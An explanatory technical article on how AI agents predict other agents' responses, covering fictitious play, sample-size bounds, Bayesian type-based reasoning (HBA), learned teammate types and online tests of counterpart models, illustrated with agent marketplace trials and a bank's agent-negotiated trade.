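# How AI agents estimate other agents' responses during deployment, and how multi-agent systems are monitored

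## What it means to estimate another agent's response

Opponent modelling, or agent modelling, is the study of how one decision-making program can predict what another will do. A program that bargains, trades or shares work with programs outside its control needs such predictions because the results of its choices depend on theirs. Much of the early work concerned contests such as chess, and researchers kept the older term "opponent" even after they began studying cases where the two sides partly cooperate (Albrecht and Stone, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, 2018). "Counterpart" is a better word for the other agent because it doesn't assume hostility.

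In December 2025, a software agent in San Francisco was looking for a bicycle for up to $100. A seller's agent was offering a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair and suggested "somewhere around $75". The buyer's agent had to name a price without knowing how the seller's agent would respond. A low offer might reduce the final price or end the conversation, while a high one would probably close the deal but waste money. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed.

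The transcript doesn't show whether $55 was a good offer. The seller's agent may always propose the midpoint, in which case an offer of $45 would have brought the price to $60. Or it may have had a floor of $65 and would have arrived there whatever the buyer tried. Both explanations fit the prices in the exchange, but the buyer's best offer next time depends on which is correct.

### Where such agents already meet

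The bicycle comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an account by the AI company Anthropic of a one-week market among 69 of its employees. Each employee got $100 and talked for under ten minutes with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about what to sell, what to buy and how to haggle. A language-model agent (a large language model that chooses actions, calls tools or exchanges messages to carry out a task) then bargained for that person on the office chat system, and nobody could step in once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market, two of which gave some people a weaker model. All the agents were versions of Claude, which presumably made it easier for them to guess each other's responses, since how a model would reply is a decent guide to how a near-copy will.

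Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second trial, in which employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and a smaller part to how they traded.

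In November 2026, the bank BNY and Microsoft had two agents negotiate a US Treasury bill trade. In its own release, carried by Targeted News Service, BNY stressed "defined parameters" and an auditable record. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent the boundaries of a satisfactory deal, the agents negotiated within them, and humans approved the result, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. BNY's system logs the messages, control checks and human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. This single proof-of-concept trade provides little evidence of how well either agent anticipated the other, and tight limits reduce how much a wrong guess can cost.

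Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why estimating another agent's response is harder than ordinary software integration. Agents work together efficiently when each can treat the other as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have trouble when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy.

### The basic terms, on one small game

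A simplified version of the bicycle trade is a game that two agents play every day. The buyer offers either $55 or $65 for an item worth $75 to it. At the same time, the seller chooses to be either flexible, accepting either price, or firm, accepting only $65. Both choices become public at the end of the day. With these invented numbers, the buyer's profit is as follows:

| Buyer's offer | Seller flexible | Seller firm |
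|---|---|---|
| $55 | 20 | 0 |
| $65 | 10 | 10 |

The *history* is the record of observed actions, messages and outcomes so far, here a list of past offers and stances. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. One seller, the coin-flipper, has the policy "flexible with probability 0.7, every day". Another, the reactor, has the policy "firm if the buyer offered $65 yesterday, otherwise flexible". The quantity to estimate is the probability that the counterpart takes action a after history H, which Albrecht and Stone write as P(a | H).

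A *best response* is whatever earns the most against a given counterpart policy. If the seller is flexible with probability q each day regardless of what happens, an offer of $55 earns 20q on average and an offer of $65 earns 10. The best response is therefore $55 when q is above one half and $65 when q is below it. No offer is best against every seller, and *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for two richer negotiation games. A buyer that doesn't estimate q can always earn 10 by offering $65, so estimation helps only if it raises the buyer's average earnings above 10.

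The *response function* maps the buyer's policy or past behaviour to what the seller then does. For the coin-flipper, it is 0.7 whatever the buyer does. The reactor holds firm after a run of $65 offers and is flexible after a run of $55 offers.

Both sellers are *stationary* because neither one's rule changes over time, although the reactor's behaviour does. A seller that studied the buyer for a month and then rewrote its rule would not be stationary. Some authors use the word only for counterparts like the coin-flipper, which have the same action probabilities in every round, so what a theorem means can depend on which definition it uses.

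*External regret* measures how much a player lost against the best fixed choice, holding the counterpart's actual moves as they were. Suppose that over ten days the seller was flexible on seven. Always offering $55 would have earned 140, and always offering $65 would have earned 100. A buyer that stuck to $65 has an external regret of 40. The sum takes for granted that the seller would have adopted the same ten stances whatever the buyer did, which is true of the coin-flipper and false of the reactor. (Policy regret, a different measure, counts the reactions too.)

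### Prediction, what-if and motive

Modelling another agent can mean at least three things. It can mean predicting whether the seller will be flexible tomorrow, predicting whether it would be flexible tomorrow if the buyer offered $55 today, or working out which goals or beliefs explain its behaviour.

A buyer that has offered the reactor $65 every day for a hundred days has seen a firm seller on every day but the first. It forecasts "firm" for the next day and is right every time. It earns $10 a day, and its external regret is zero because no fixed offer does better against that record of stances. Yet if it switched to $55, it would lose one day's profit and then earn $20 a day, twice as much as now, for as long as the game lasts.

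Watching for longer doesn't help, because the history contains no day that followed an offer of $55. An agent's record covers only the situations its own behaviour brought about. Those are enough for prediction if the agent carries on as before, but the what-if question is about other situations. To learn what follows an offer of $55, the buyer has to make one, and such experiments cost money. The problem is worse in real haggling than in the toy game, because stances stay hidden, so a seller that accepts $65 hasn't revealed whether it would have taken $55.

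The buyer can sometimes study other people's trades instead, but other buyers had reasons for their offers. If they tend to bid low when the goods look shabby or the seller seems eager, low bids will succeed more often in their records than they would for a buyer who always bids low.

Anthropic ran the *Project Deal* market four times, so it could test what would have happened if a different model had negotiated. The same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Two negotiations can differ by chance, so the averages are better evidence. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. An agent in a live market can't make this comparison because it has no parallel runs.

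Knowing another agent's motives would make its responses much easier to predict. A buyer that knew the seller's floor price and what the seller believed about the buyer could work out the seller's reply to offers nobody has made yet. But different motives can produce the same conduct (a firm seller may have high costs, or may think the buyer is desperate), so inferring motive from conduct requires an assumption. The usual assumption is that the other agent is maximising something, an approach Albrecht and Stone describe as utility reconstruction. An agent acting on someone's behalf may also pursue a goal that poorly matches what its owner wants, and *Project Swap* measured a gap of this kind.

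### Fictitious play

The simplest way to estimate a counterpart's response is to count its past actions. Fictitious play, which goes back to a 1951 paper by George Brown, uses this method. In the version Liu and colleagues describe for a game played in rounds, if the counterpart has played an action k times in the past t − 1 rounds, the agent gives that action probability k/(t − 1) in round t. The agent then chooses the best response to this belief. For example, a buyer that has seen the seller be flexible on seven of ten days gives flexibility a probability of 0.7. It expects a payoff of 14 from offering $55 and 10 from offering $65, so it offers $55. The next day it adds one more observation and repeats the calculation.

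This works against the coin-flipper because the observed frequency approaches the true probability, so the buyer settles on the right offer. But it can fail against the reactor. A buyer that inherits the hundred days of $65 offers will estimate that the seller is almost certainly firm, offer $65 again and see a firm seller, which seems to confirm the estimate.

A hostile seller can do more damage. Plain fictitious play is deterministic, so a seller that knows the method can compute each day's offer in advance, and can be flexible when the buyer will offer $65 and firm when it will offer $55. If the buyer breaks ties in favour of $65, it then alternates between the two offers and earns 10, 0, 10, 0, an average of 5. Either fixed offer would have averaged 10 against the same stances, so the buyer's regret grows by an average of 5 a day without limit.

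The standard fix, called smooth fictitious play, is to add random noise to the comparison in the second step, which makes the offer hard to anticipate. Liu and colleagues state that with Gaussian noise whose scale shrinks as 1/√t, expected external regret after T rounds grows no faster than √T, whatever sequence of policies the counterpart plays. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T. Against a counterpart with fixed action probabilities, average performance approaches the best attainable.

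The guarantee is strong, but it covers only external regret, which is already zero for the buyer stuck at $65 opposite the reactor. Noise would occasionally make the buyer try $55, but each trial would add only one flexible day to a long count of firm ones.

### What counting costs

The buyer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, to calculate how many days of observation are enough for a given accuracy, whatever the true probability. With n independent observations, the chance that the observed frequency misses the true probability by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For accuracy within 0.1 and 95% confidence, the buyer needs this bound to be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.1. Then n must be at least ln(40)/0.02, or about 184.4, so 185 observations are enough. Fewer may be enough, since the textbook normal approximation gives about 96 in the worst case.

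For comparison, the 69 agents in the real run of *Project Deal* made 186 deals, and each agent took part in about five. The whole market produced about as many deals as the bound requires to estimate one probability for one counterpart.

The buyer usually needs to estimate more than one probability. Suppose the seller's stance depends on the last three days of play. Each day has four possible outcomes (two offers times two stances), so there are 4³ = 64 situations, each with its own probability to estimate. At 185 observations per situation, the buyer needs 11,840 days, or more than 32 years of daily trading, even if all 64 situations occur equally often. They won't, and a situation that comes up on one day in a thousand needs about 185,000 days to produce 185 observations. Also, 95% confidence in each estimate does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. A simple correction for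 this raises the requirement to 393 observations per situation, or about 25,000 in total.

More generally, Albrecht and Stone note that if behaviour depends on the past n observations and each can take m values, there are up to mⁿ separate distributions to store. With ten actions a side and the same three-round memory, the number of distributions rises from 64 to a million. Liu and colleagues point out that the method fails in natural language because exact messages rarely repeat, which leaves almost nothing to count.

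Most later work tries to reduce the number of observations an agent needs. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Chakraborty and Stone that tracks frequencies under short and long memories at once and uses the shortest memory that predicts about as well as the longest. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker agent first assumes its opponent plays the equilibrium strategy (what a rational opponent would play), then gradually shifts that forecast towards the play it observes, so it has a usable forecast from the first hand. Each of these shortcuts relies on an assumption about the other agent, and the agent using it does worse when that assumption is wrong.

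A more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better decision. In the toy game, an agent makes the same offer whether its estimate is 0.55 or 0.95, but makes the opposite offer at 0.45. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) observe in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* that nearly all work in the field assumes better estimates produce better play, and that many studies never report an experiment that tests this. They add that exploiting a weakness immediately may be a mistake, since it shows the opponent what the agent has learned.

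### The methods as they stood in 2018

Albrecht and Stone grouped methods for modelling other agents into seven families, shortly before language models changed how agents are built. Policy reconstruction estimates the counterpart's action probabilities from its observed actions. The simplest case, fictitious play, uses the frequency of each past action. Classification assigns the counterpart a label such as "aggressive", usually with a model that is built before the interaction and hard to revise during it. Plan recognition infers the goal and plan behind a series of actions, often by matching them against a library of known plans, and mostly assumes that the counterpart is unaware of the observer. Recursive reasoning simulates the counterpart's own reasoning about the modeller ("I think that you think"), and each added level requires more computation. Graphical models represent the counterpart's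 beliefs and preferences as a network of variables, but work poorly for long sequences of decisions. Group modelling treats a team as a unit because teammates' choices are correlated. Type-based reasoning starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the counterpart and updates the probability of each as it observes actions, so it needs far fewer observations than counting action frequencies does. It can adapt within a few moves if one of the hypotheses is true or nearly true. Otherwise, its predictions can be wrong, and the agent can't detect this from those probabilities alone.

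## Choosing among a list of possible behaviours

An agent that meets a stranger for one short job can't collect 185 observations to estimate a single probability. It can instead choose among a few complete hypotheses about how the stranger behaves, which is called type-based reasoning. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is a general algorithm for doing this. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) designed it in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* for an agent that doesn't know who the others are or how they behave, and has no agreement with them about communication or roles.

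Researchers call the cooperative form of this problem *ad hoc teamwork*. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and a later formal definition by Stone and colleagues. HBA also covers cases outside teamwork, because each player can have its own payoffs.

### One cycle of HBA

The setting is a *stochastic Bayesian game*. At each step the game is in some state, such as an arrangement of players on a grid, and every player has a private type that determines its payoffs and action probabilities. The players act simultaneously and collect their payoffs. The game then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action, and stops when it reaches a terminal state. An HBA agent sees the states and everyone's actions. It doesn't know the other players' types or the distribution that assigns them, so it uses a list of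 possible types supplied by its designer and maintains a belief over that list.

Suppose an agent must decide each morning whether to join a counterpart on a shared job. The job earns the agent 10 if the counterpart cooperates and nothing if it doesn't, while working alone earns 6. Whether or not it joins, the agent learns by evening what the counterpart did. The agent's list has two types of counterpart. Type A cooperates with probability 0.8 every day and type B with probability 0.5, so the shared job is worth 8 on average with A and 5 with B.

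The agent starts by assigning types A and B a probability of 0.5 each. When the counterpart cooperates on the first day, the agent multiplies each type's prior by the probability of cooperation under that type, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B. It divides both results by their sum so that they add up to 1, which raises the probability of A to 0.615. It then weights the two types' forecasts by these updated probabilities, takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and repeats the process with the next observation.

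| Counterpart's record | Belief in A | Forecast of cooperation | Value of joint job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 | 0.65 | 6.5 | join |
| cooperated | 0.62 | 0.68 | 6.8 | join |
| cooperated, failed | 0.39 | 0.62 | 6.2 | join |
| cooperated, failed, failed | 0.20 | 0.56 | 5.6 | work alone |

The belief settles faster when the types behave more differently. Each cooperation multiplies the odds on A by 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises by 0.470 or falls by 0.916. If A is the true type, the average change is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193 a step. The logarithm is 0 at even odds and 4.595 at 99 to 1, so moving from one to the other takes about 24 observations on average. Individual runs vary a lot because one failure cancels nearly two cooperations.

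In this example the agent's choice doesn't affect the counterpart, so the agent only has to compare today's payoffs. In general HBA plans ahead, using an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. The equation defines the value of an action as its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. HBA is named after Bellman and John Harsanyi, who introduced games with private types in 1967. For every action, HBA works through the possible replies, the states that could follow and its own next choices, weighting each path by its beliefs about the types and the actions each type predicts. The number of paths grows exponentially with the planning depth. Two players with two actions each can produce about a million sequences in ten rounds and about a trillion in twenty, so HBA has to sample paths in larger problems.

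### What a short list assumes

The list needs only 24 observations, rather than 185, because it assumes the probability is either 0.8 or 0.5, whereas the earlier figure holds whatever the true probability is. Suppose the counterpart really cooperates 65% of the time. The log-odds then drift towards B by about 0.015 a step, slowly enough that the belief can wander for hundreds of days. The agent eventually becomes almost certain of B, and further data only makes it more certain. It therefore works alone for 6 when the joint job is worth 6.5.

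A designer could allow any probability between 0 and 1 instead of a short list, but would lose most of the saving in data. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) cites a result by Mou and colleagues that beliefs about an unknown parameter converge on its true value at a rate of 1/√t after t observations. At that rate, ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. With a short list of distinct types, the odds in favour of the true type grow exponentially with the number of observations.

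The list also lets an agent estimate responses to actions it has never tried. Suppose the buyer in the toy bicycle trade has always offered $65 and has seen 99 firm days in a row. Its list contains the reactor (firm after a $65 offer, otherwise flexible) and a stubborn seller that is firm 99% of the time regardless. The reactor would certainly produce that record, while the stubborn seller would produce it with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. If the buyer initially considered the two equally likely, its belief in the reactor rises to 0.73. An offer of $55 will almost certainly fail today, but if the seller is the reactor, it will be flexible tomorrow. Over two days, switching to $55 earns about $15 on average, compared with $20 for staying at $65. Over three days, switching earns about $32, compared with $30 for staying, because the buyer can return to $65 if the seller is still firm on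 the second day.

So an HBA buyer will run the experiment if it plans three days ahead, but not if it plans only two. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) points out that the algorithm needs no separate rule for exploration because the planning step counts the value of what an action might reveal. But the forecast for $55 comes entirely from the list, so a buyer without the reactor on its list would have no reason to try that offer.

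### Three ways to weigh the evidence

Multiplying probabilities, as in the worked example, gives what Albrecht and colleagues call the *product posterior*. They compare it with two alternatives, assuming that the true types are on the list.

The guarantee for the product posterior is based on a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer. The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means the agent must assign a positive probability to every course of play that has a positive true probability. A list that includes the counterpart's true type, with a prior above zero, meets this condition. Then, for any tolerance ε, there is a time after which the agent's probabilities for future play are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true ones, whatever strategy the agent follows. If every player learns this way and maximises its expected long-term payoff, play also converges to a Nash equilibrium, where each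 player's policy is a best response to the others'. Kalai and Lehrer studied games with a single state. Albrecht and colleagues extend the prediction result to many states by treating the environment as an extra player whose moves are the state changes.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use the prediction result but not the equilibrium result, since a stranger may not reason this way at all. The prediction result doesn't establish how long forecasts take to become accurate, and forecasts can be accurate even if the agent doesn't know the counterpart's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a counterpart cooperates as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type retaliates forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates will predict perfectly but never learn which type it faces, although the difference matters a great deal if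 it is considering defecting. Counterparts that hold beliefs about the agent pose another problem. Work by Nachbar and by Foster and Young shows that in some games such players can't predict correctly while also playing optimally given their beliefs.

The product posterior also fails if the counterpart switches types. Suppose one type always goes left, another always goes right, and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen both moves, each type has assigned probability zero to an observed move, so both products are zero and the belief is undefined. A single mistake by the counterpart can likewise reduce a deterministic type's probability to zero, and Albrecht and Stone warn that people often make mistakes. If every type gives every move a nonzero probability, the belief stays defined but becomes slow to change. After 100 days with type A from the worked example,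 the log-odds are about 19. If the counterpart then turns into type B, the agent needs about 86 more observations on average to return to even odds.

The *sum posterior* adds up the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions. With the left-going and right-going types, the totals grow in proportion to how often each type is active, so the belief converges to the true mixture. But adding loses information when types can produce the same actions. If the counterpart always goes left, and the list has "always left" and "left or right at random", their totals grow by 1 and ½ per step, so the belief stays at two thirds for "always left" and one third for the random type. In the worked example, if A is the true type, its total would grow by 0.68 per step on average and B's by 0.5, so the belief in A would settle at 0.58 however long the agent watched.

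Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the truth if the average overlap between the listed types' choices and the average randomness within each type both go to zero. They defend the randomness condition by noting that learning agents typically explore at first and then settle down. They also argue that designers should avoid overlapping types because planning against near-duplicates wastes computation. Still, this is a demanding condition, and two types as ordinary as A and B never meet it.

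When there are several counterparts, their types may be linked. Suppose two counterparts always take opposite types, one going left whenever the other goes right. The sum posterior tracks each counterpart separately, so it gives all four combinations a probability of ¼, including the two that never occur. The *correlated posterior* multiplies the counterparts' probabilities within each time step before adding over time, so it learns the link, under the same two conditions on overlap and randomness. However, it requires a much larger calculation. With five counterparts and ten types each, the sum posterior needs 50 weights, while the correlated posterior needs 100,000, one for each combination of types.

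For counterparts that keep one type for a while and then change, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use a sum that gives recent observations more weight and eventually drops old ones.

### Foraging robots and museum visitors

Their main test of HBA was *level-based foraging*, a simulation in which players on a grid collect food. Each player and each item of food has a level, and players standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Some items therefore need several players, and a player that walks to the wrong item wastes its own time and its teammates' time.

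In the hardest version, HBA controlled one of three players on a 10 × 10 grid with eight items of food. The other two followed simple rules, such as going to the nearest visible food, or were learning algorithms. With probability 0.2, a player was "defective" and changed its type at random every 10 to 30 steps. Every type on HBA's list was wrong, because the list contained only four rules, all with unlimited sight, while the players that followed rules could see only a limited distance. Over 1,000 runs, HBA still earned more than twice as much per step in completed tasks as each of three learning algorithms that started without a list. With the weighted sum, it earned more than three times as much. It finished 83% of the tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the others.

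Listed rules that only approximated a counterpart's behaviour were evidently good enough here. The two learning algorithms among the counterparts came to behave much like listed rules, and HBA's belief often settled on those rules. Six people who played the same 1,000 games finished every one, and the best of them was more efficient than a version of HBA that always knew the true types. The paper attributes this partly to better planning.

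Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA at the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition in London, where 427 visitors played 20-round matches. Each visitor played one match against HBA and one against an algorithm that counts action frequencies, in random order and without being told which was which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains in the short run by defecting. HBA had five types for this game, four of which reacted to the other player's moves, and it planned up to ten rounds ahead. In over 28% of its matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened in matches against the frequency counter. The combined payoff of algorithm and visitor was higher with HBA, but the two algorithms' own average payoffs did not differ significantly.

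In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the frequency counter, though average payoffs again did not differ significantly. The authors attribute the higher winning rate to HBA's faster recognition of changed behaviour. HBA estimated that visitors changed type about every 2.5 rounds, but that estimate depends on the list. HBA could misclassify a visitor with one consistent but unlisted habit as one who keeps switching.

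### Why the starting belief matters

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior affects HBA's performance, since it might matter little if HBA can find the true type quickly. They used the complete set of 78 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. They generated types in three ways: agents that lead, follow or punish; evolved decision trees; and evolved neural networks. HBA received nine random types plus the true one. It played with either a randomly generated type for 100 rounds or one of two versions of fictitious play for 10,000 rounds. They repeated each pairing ten times and compared ten ways of setting the prior.

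HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. The prior still had lasting effects on payoffs, many of them statistically significant, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the counterpart adapted to those moves before HBA's beliefs had converged. Planning far enough ahead reduced the effect, because HBA could recover from a bad start, but planning only somewhat further ahead could increase it, because HBA then considered differences between types that a short-sighted agent would have ignored.

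The experimenters could also steer the outcome by choosing the prior. A "utility" prior favours types against which HBA would earn a lot over the first five rounds, and it consistently gave HBA a higher payoff than equal probabilities did. A "Stackelberg" prior favours types that would themselves do well against HBA's best play, and it raised both the counterpart's payoff and the total. Putting most of the probability on a random half of the list had no consistent effect, so the gains didn't come merely from concentrating belief on fewer types. With the utility prior, HBA starts by acting as if the counterpart were a profitable one, which can help if that is true and is quickly corrected if it isn't. The true type was on the list in all these tests, so they don't show how a prior performs when every type is wrong.

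### Finishing the job with the wrong types

Some wrong lists do no harm. In another example from the same paper, the agent has to match a counterpart's move once, and the counterpart plays left, right, left, right. The list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each predicts only about half the moves in the long run, but both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the agent succeeds by that move at the latest. If the list contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, though it keeps calculating that success is one step away.

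Albrecht and colleagues separate these cases by comparing an ideal process, in which the agent always knows the counterparts' types, with the real one, in which it relies on its list. They look for a *probabilistic bisimulation*, a way of grouping states that makes the two processes equivalent. The starting state must match itself, finished states may match only finished states, and from any two states in the same group, both processes must have the same probability of moving into each group. If such a grouping exists, the agent with the wrong list has the same chance of finishing within t steps as the fully informed agent, for every t. The types can be wrong about individual actions as long as the errors don't change the probabilities of moving between groups.

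Designers can check for a bisimulation with existing model-checking software, but the check requires the counterpart's true behaviour as an input, so it can only show that a list is good enough for counterparts the designer has specified. An agent facing a counterpart whose behaviour is unknown has to test its types against the moves it observes, which is a separate statistical problem.

### Learning the types instead of listing them

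Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concede that writing types by hand is cumbersome in complex domains. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), ad hoc teamwork traditionally relied on Bayesian beliefs over a discrete set of teammates, while more recent work uses neural networks to learn a compact representation of a teammate's policy.

TALENTS, a system from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), combines the two. Trained agents first play many games together. A neural network then learns to compress each stretch of play into a short vector from which it can predict the player's next actions. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and each cluster becomes a type. Finally, the system trains a cooperating agent with simulated partners from every cluster, giving it each partner's cluster as input.

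During play, each type assigns probabilities to the partner's next action, and TALENTS multiplies the type's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the type gave to the actual action. With η = 1, this gives the product posterior. TALENTS then adds a step called *fixed share*, which redistributes a small fraction α of the total weight equally among all the types. With two types and α = 0.05, neither weight can fall below 0.025. In the earlier example of a counterpart that turned from A into B after 100 days, the agent would need about 16 observations or fewer to return to even odds, instead of 86. TALENTS then plays the response it learned for the type with the most weight. HBA would instead plan against the weighted mixture of types, which takes more computation when choosing an action.

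The developers tested TALENTS in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and fill orders against the clock. With unfamiliar artificial partners in the Open kitchen, the version of TALENTS that learned from the most varied population scored 842. GAMMA, which also learns from simulated partners but doesn't cluster them into types, scored 574, and an agent trained directly with the population scored 470. In a kitchen with a strict division of labour, the directly trained agent scored higher than TALENTS, 79 to 57. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the sharing step failed to adjust and earned less for the rest of the game. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative.

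The clusters are still a list, and the developers acknowledge that TALENTS generalises only to partners who resemble those in its training data. They also say that with a new kind of partner, it will do no worse than the response to the closest known type. But the bound behind this claim applies to errors in predicting the partner's actions, so it doesn't directly limit how many points the team loses when TALENTS misjudges a partner.

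Other work relaxes different requirements. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for agents that can't observe the full state or their teammates' actions, even during training. *The Collaboration Gap* tests whether language models can adapt to unfamiliar partners through ordinary conversation, without joint training or an agreed protocol.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) searches for teammate behaviours that the list leaves out. Its training procedure alternates between generating teammates with which the current agent does badly and training the agent to work with them. It measures how badly the agent does by *cooperative regret*, the team's return when the teammate plays with its ideal partner minus the return when it plays with the agent. Maximising regret alone tends to produce teammates that cooperate with their ideal partner and sabotage anyone else. ROTATE therefore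 also rewards teammates for being competent in every state the agent visits in training, because a teammate could otherwise be helpful at the start and obstructive later. Wang, Nativi and colleagues report significantly better results with unseen teammates than earlier methods achieved in Overcooked and level-based foraging. However, ROTATE's teammates respond only to the current state, so they don't learn from the agent or remember its past actions.

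An agent can fail even if its list includes every possible teammate. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents that must each pick up one of two objects, at the same moment and only once, and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent may have both on its list and still fail with at least one of them some of the time, because it has to choose before seeing what its teammate does.

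## Testing a model of the counterpart during play, and limiting the loss if it is wrong

An agent can become certain that its counterpart is one of the types it considers, even when all of those types are wrong. Suppose the agent in the shared-job example considers two types, A (cooperates with probability 0.8) and B (0.5), but the counterpart cooperates with probability 0.2. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about eight days on average to become 99% sure of B. After 100 days with 20 cooperations, it is practically certain of B, although a real type B would cooperate that rarely in fewer than one in a billion such runs.

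As Albrecht and colleagues point out, the posterior only compares the types with each other, so it can't show whether the favoured type predicts the counterpart's actions accurately. To check that, the agent has to compare the type's predictions directly with the counterpart's recorded actions. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a test that does this during play.

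The agent can test a single type this way, or the weighted forecast of all its types. Testing the weighted forecast is usually more useful, since HBA plans with it.

### Comparing the real record with simulated ones

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the counterpart has three possible actions. Over five steps, it took actions that the agent's model had given probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. None of these probabilities was zero, so the agent can't reject the model outright. Counting how often each action occurred doesn't help much, because the model predicted a different distribution at every step.

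One workable score divides the model's probability for the action taken by its highest probability for any action at that step, then averages these ratios across steps. The five actions score 0.47, while actions drawn from the model would score 0.81 on average. There are only 243 possible sequences of five actions, few enough to check them all. Sequences scoring 0.47 or less have a total probability of about 0.3% under the model, which is good reason to doubt it.

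With 20 actions there are about ten trillion sequences after only ten steps, so the algorithm samples them. After each move, it does the following:

1. It adds the counterpart's action to the real record. It also draws an action from the model's prediction for the same situation and adds that to a comparison record.
2. It draws further actions from the same prediction to extend a set of simulated records, typically 50 of them.
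3. It scores the real record and the comparison record and takes the difference, averaged over all the steps so far.
4. It calculates the same difference for each simulated record, which shows how large the differences tend to be when the model is true.
5. It fits a curve to the simulated differences and checks how far out on that curve the real difference lies.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the differences eventually follow an ordinary bell curve if the scores have fixed limits and the model's predictions stay random. Early in play, the differences can be so lopsided that an ordinary bell curve fits them badly.

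A p-value is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the model is true. The algorithm approximates this by dividing the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak, which is easier to compute. It rejects the model when this ratio falls below 0.01. On a normal distribution, that happens about 3.03 standard deviations from the centre, and a true model would produce a difference at least that large only 0.24% of the time. For a single check, the rule is therefore stricter than a conventional 1% test.

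### What the test detects and what it misses

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the algorithm on counterparts that followed a random sequence of probability distributions and ignored what the agent did. For each of 2, 10 and 20 actions, they simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a correct model and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the algorithm's accuracy (the share of steps on which it made the right decision) was often close to 100%, even with 20 actions.

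A score based only on overall action frequencies failed to detect wrong models. It measures the overlap between how often the counterpart took each action and how often the model predicted it on average. Over thousands of steps, these random behaviours all use every action about equally often, so a wrong model has the same averages as the right one. Adding either of two scores that compare actions with predictions step by step fixed the problem, although one of them needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

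The method needs little computation. Ten simulated records gave about 90% accuracy, 50 raised it by up to ten percentage points, and 100 brought almost no further gain. With 20 actions and 100 simulated records, a cycle took less than 1 millisecond on an ordinary processor, or less than 10 milliseconds when it included fitting the curve.

The algorithm did less well with counterparts that adapt. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested it on the 78 two-player games and the three kinds of generated agents from the study of prior beliefs. It generally accepted correct models, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed, whichever scores it used.

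The test can only use reactions that the agent's own moves provoked. A decision-tree counterpart might have one branch for each of the agent's possible past moves. If the model is wrong only about branches the agent never triggers, playing longer will not expose the error. For example, the bicycle buyer who always offers $65 never sees how the seller responds to $55.

When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the agent act at random, accuracy on wrong models improved significantly, especially for decision trees, but remained fairly low for neural networks. Random play can miss reactions that depend on a specific sequence of moves. With two actions, the chance that ten random moves match a particular sequence is 1 in 1,024. Two networks can also be formally different but have almost identical action probabilities, in which case missing the difference probably matters little. Random play also lowers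 the agent's payoff, because the agent is no longer choosing moves for what they earn.

After repeated rejections, the agent can try a different list of types or fall back on a *maximin* policy, which has the best worst-case outcome, such as always offering $65 in the toy bicycle game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend treating the p-value as one piece of evidence among several.

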